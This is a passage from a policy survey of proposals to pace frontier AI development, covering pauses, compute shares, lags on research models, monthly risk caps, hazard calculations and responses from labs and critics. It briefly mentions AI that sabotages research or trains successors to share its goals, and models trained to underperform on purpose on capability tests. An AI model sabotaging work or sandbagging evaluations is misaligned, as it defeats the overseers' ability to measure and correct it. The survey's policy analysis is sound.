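| Minimum shares | At least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | What each company's chips are doing, and that it publishes the safety work |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model does each piece of research |
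| Risk cap | At most 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then move to the minimum shares or the lag, and eventually to the risk cap. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

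### Loopholes

A company under a pause could stockpile training data, and its staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. If it had to reserve a minimum share of its compute for customers, it could hire an outside firm to generate training data with its models and count that firm as a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

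The safety share is harder to enforce because much research improves both safety and capability. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that its rivals could use. But companies would also avoid using their best secret methods in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to their strongest models. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent and raising it to 25 percent once the publication rules work.

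To enforce the lag, auditors have to decide what counts as AI research. Designing a training run clearly counts, while summarizing papers for an engineer is a harder case. But the lag delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

Of the four rules, only the risk cap rewards a company for anything that makes its work safer. For example, a company could stay under the cap by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing power, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

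### What 1 percent a month permits

Suppose a company stays exactly at the cap for 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff period plus a year's delay. Its cumulative hazard H is 0.3, so the probability that it causes a catastrophe is 26 percent. With three such companies, the combined H is 0.9 and the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 59 percent.

The AI Futures Project had hoped to reduce the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A 40 percent risk means an H of 0.51, or 0.95 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months. But pacing is supposed to lengthen the takeoff period. If it lasted 30 months, each company would have to stay at 0.57 percent a month to meet the same target.

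A monthly cap, like any limit on single steps, doesn't limit total hazard, but Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would. If an industry-wide budget of 0.51 were split equally among three companies, each would get 0.17, and one that used 0.10 in a reckless month would have 0.07 left. A company that had used up its budget would have to withdraw its dangerous models rather than just pause, because its existing models would still carry state risk.

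### A ceiling and a deadline together

Governments want to limit delay as well as danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline, meaning that each level of capability would arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

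Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would have 20 times the usual amount for that work but, because of diminishing returns, would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Its safety knowledge, S, would grow by 0.236 a month instead of 0.086, so each halving would take 0.69/0.236, or 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings would take about 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows.

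This leaves a little room for error. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months devoted entirely to it would be too short. The laboratory could not then keep both promises under any rule, whatever order it did its research in. Safety research would actually have to be more productive than that, because a laboratory that does only safety research never reaches the final model.

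### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's solution, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, a year late.

Growing computing power makes this possible. At full speed, the laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research. Its total computing power quadruples every year, so half of the total in any month equals one eighth of the total a year later. The laboratory can therefore do the same research a year later, at the same speed, with 12.5 percent of its computing power and put the other 87.5 percent into safety. Every level of capability arrives exactly 12 months late, which just meets the deadline.

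The plan keeps the hazard below the ceiling if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe under the plan is 8 percent. Gan compares this with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure uses the original productivity assumption. At the lower productivity, Gan's equations give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed, so the plan reduces risk by more than Gan's comparison suggests.

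Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because computing power grows about a thousandfold in that time and most of the value comes at the end. It is hard to imagine a company paying for its chips for 30 months without customers, and the model doesn't require the company to pay for them.

Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the laboratory could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, and the risk would be 8 percent at the assumed productivity.

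All of this depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of it stopped being useful during the takeoff period, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

A rule can't fix both the risk and the schedule when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, by 25 months if research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With minimum shares of computing power, development ends in month 30 whatever the researchers discover, but the risk varies. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. A 21-month lag on research models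 raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay near the end.

Gan compares this choice with a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman studied in 1974. A pollution tax fixes the price but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. Weitzman showed that the quota is better when the harm from each extra unit of pollution rises steeply, and the tax is better when the cost of each extra cut rises steeply.

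For AI, this reasoning gives some support to fixing the dates, because each extra percentage point of extinction risk is about as bad as the one before, while the harm from delay could jump in the month when a rival overtakes the developer. The case for fixing the risk is stronger if no rival is close or if the rival has agreed to the same rule.

A ceiling limits only the monthly risk. A laboratory that spent 50 months at Gan's ceiling would run a total risk of more than 90 percent. Across ten versions of the scenario with different assumptions about safety research, the ceiling's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranged from a 74-percentage-point fall to a 24-point rise. Minimum shares reduced the probability in all ten, by 15 to 71 points.

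### Can anyone measure a monthly existential risk?

The AI Futures Project proposes that several independent organizations estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period, and that the government take a weighted average of the estimates. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't quantify the risk.

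Errors in the estimates would matter greatly. If the true risk were three times the estimate, three companies that appeared to be at the 1 percent cap for 30 months would together have a 93 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the true risk were a third of the estimate, they would have a 26 percent chance. Errors of this size are quite possible, because expert estimates of AI risk differ widely.

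Averaging can let a single high estimate decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 10 percent. The average is 3.5 percent, so the company fails, although two of the three assessors would have passed it. The company then has a strong incentive to get the third assessor replaced. The regulator could use the middle estimate instead, but would then ignore the highest estimate even if it was right.

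In August the AI Futures Project called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which was on the project's blog by the end of November, Westover (2026) argues against using a similar system for now, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments under strong pressure to approve, and companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval."

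Westover also objects that these rules overlook dangers other than deployment, such as the theft of a model or the recipe for making it, and that developers should test their ability to stop before they urgently need it. The first objection has less force against the August proposal, which was meant to cover everything a company does. The problem of measurement applies to both proposals.

Rough estimates could still be useful for comparing companies. If the assessors are all wrong by the same factor, they can still identify which company is taking the most risk, but they can't tell whether the safest one is safe enough.

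### Measuring something easier

Computing power is the most popular substitute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it improves capabilities, and publish independently audited totals. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research. They estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

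Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough, and limiting the share of computing power used for capability research has only a temporary effect because total computing power keeps growing. If that total doubles every six months, a company that cuts the share from 64 to 15 percent will be back to its original amount of computing power for capability research in about 13 months. A fixed limit on the number of chips would last longer. Larsen and Dean also concede that capability research is hard to define precisely, which gives companies a reason to argue about borderline computing jobs.

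A regulator could also measure what the models can do. The AI Futures Project suggests combining many benchmarks into one index and keeping some tests private. Companies might train their models to underperform, but the group thinks auditors could detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tasks it appears to fail.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

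Perplexity is much easier to calculate than existential risk. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea. Even with a perfect measure of ability, somebody would have to decide at each limit whether the safeguards were adequate, which is the harder part of OpenAI's proposal.

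Legal liability is another possible substitute, since it makes companies pay for harm without requiring anyone to estimate the risk beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a vital tool that isn't enough on its own. It is insufficient for existential risk because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

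### Anthropic's six weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

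Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Amodei suggests that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

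Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgments are compatible. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but its other research continues, so AI progress as a whole hardly slows.

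In Gan's scenario, if every laboratory actually stopped capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff, the risk would fall from 75 to about 71 percent. A delay of 2 or 3 days would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point. These estimates count only the time gained. If Anthropic's work on security prevents a theft, the six weeks could reduce the risk by far more.

The waiting period does more, according to the same group's modeling:

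| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model and get similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence, 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "even an extra year or two", which is far more than any of these measures would gain.

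Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects this to take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

### Acting only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favors a conditional approach in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research, or to making existing AI more widely useful. Until then, the government would invest in measures worth taking even if the danger never appears, such as better cybersecurity and ways of verifying what data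 centers are doing.

This is a policy in the decision-theoretic sense, and it could appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate its own development can accept a strict threshold because they expect no one to reach it. IFP considers the evidence for such automation mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models improved faster than the earlier trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August 2026.

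The approach works only if the government can act quickly once a company crosses the threshold. IFP cites data suggesting that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length would more than triple if the government took a year to respond. The threshold therefore has to be well below the dangerous level, so the government has to act while the evidence is still weak.

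### Critics of pacing

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it supports rules that would benefit itself. Some of the proposed rules would protect established companies even if nobody intended it. If every company must limit capability research to the same share of its computing power, a company with ten times as many chips as a newcomer can still do ten times as much of it. Under a pause, the leader can keep selling the best model while no one is allowed to build a better one.

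The risk cap has a less obvious version of the problem, because it applies to each company and so the total risk rises with the number of companies. Ten companies that each run a 1 percent risk a month for 30 months would together have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. To prevent this, a regulator could shrink every company's allowance, refuse newcomers, or auction a fixed total amount of risk, as some governments do with pollution permits. An auction would at least let a safer newcomer enter by buying a share.

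The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a limit on computing power would apply to all companies equally. The rules that are easiest to apply fairly to existing companies may therefore be the ones that most protect those companies from new competitors.

Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack plans its supporters don't hold and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

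Other critics think the current steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h. In this view, the driver needs to stop. Slowing down would prevent the fall only if the driver used the extra time to find out where the edge is.

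In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) warns that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably end it for a long time. If so, a pause that governments meant to be temporary could remove the option of building superintelligence later. Moving computing power from research to customers would carry less of this risk because it would keep revenue coming in. Under Gan's plan to learn first and replay later, investors would have to wait 30 months for any revenue.
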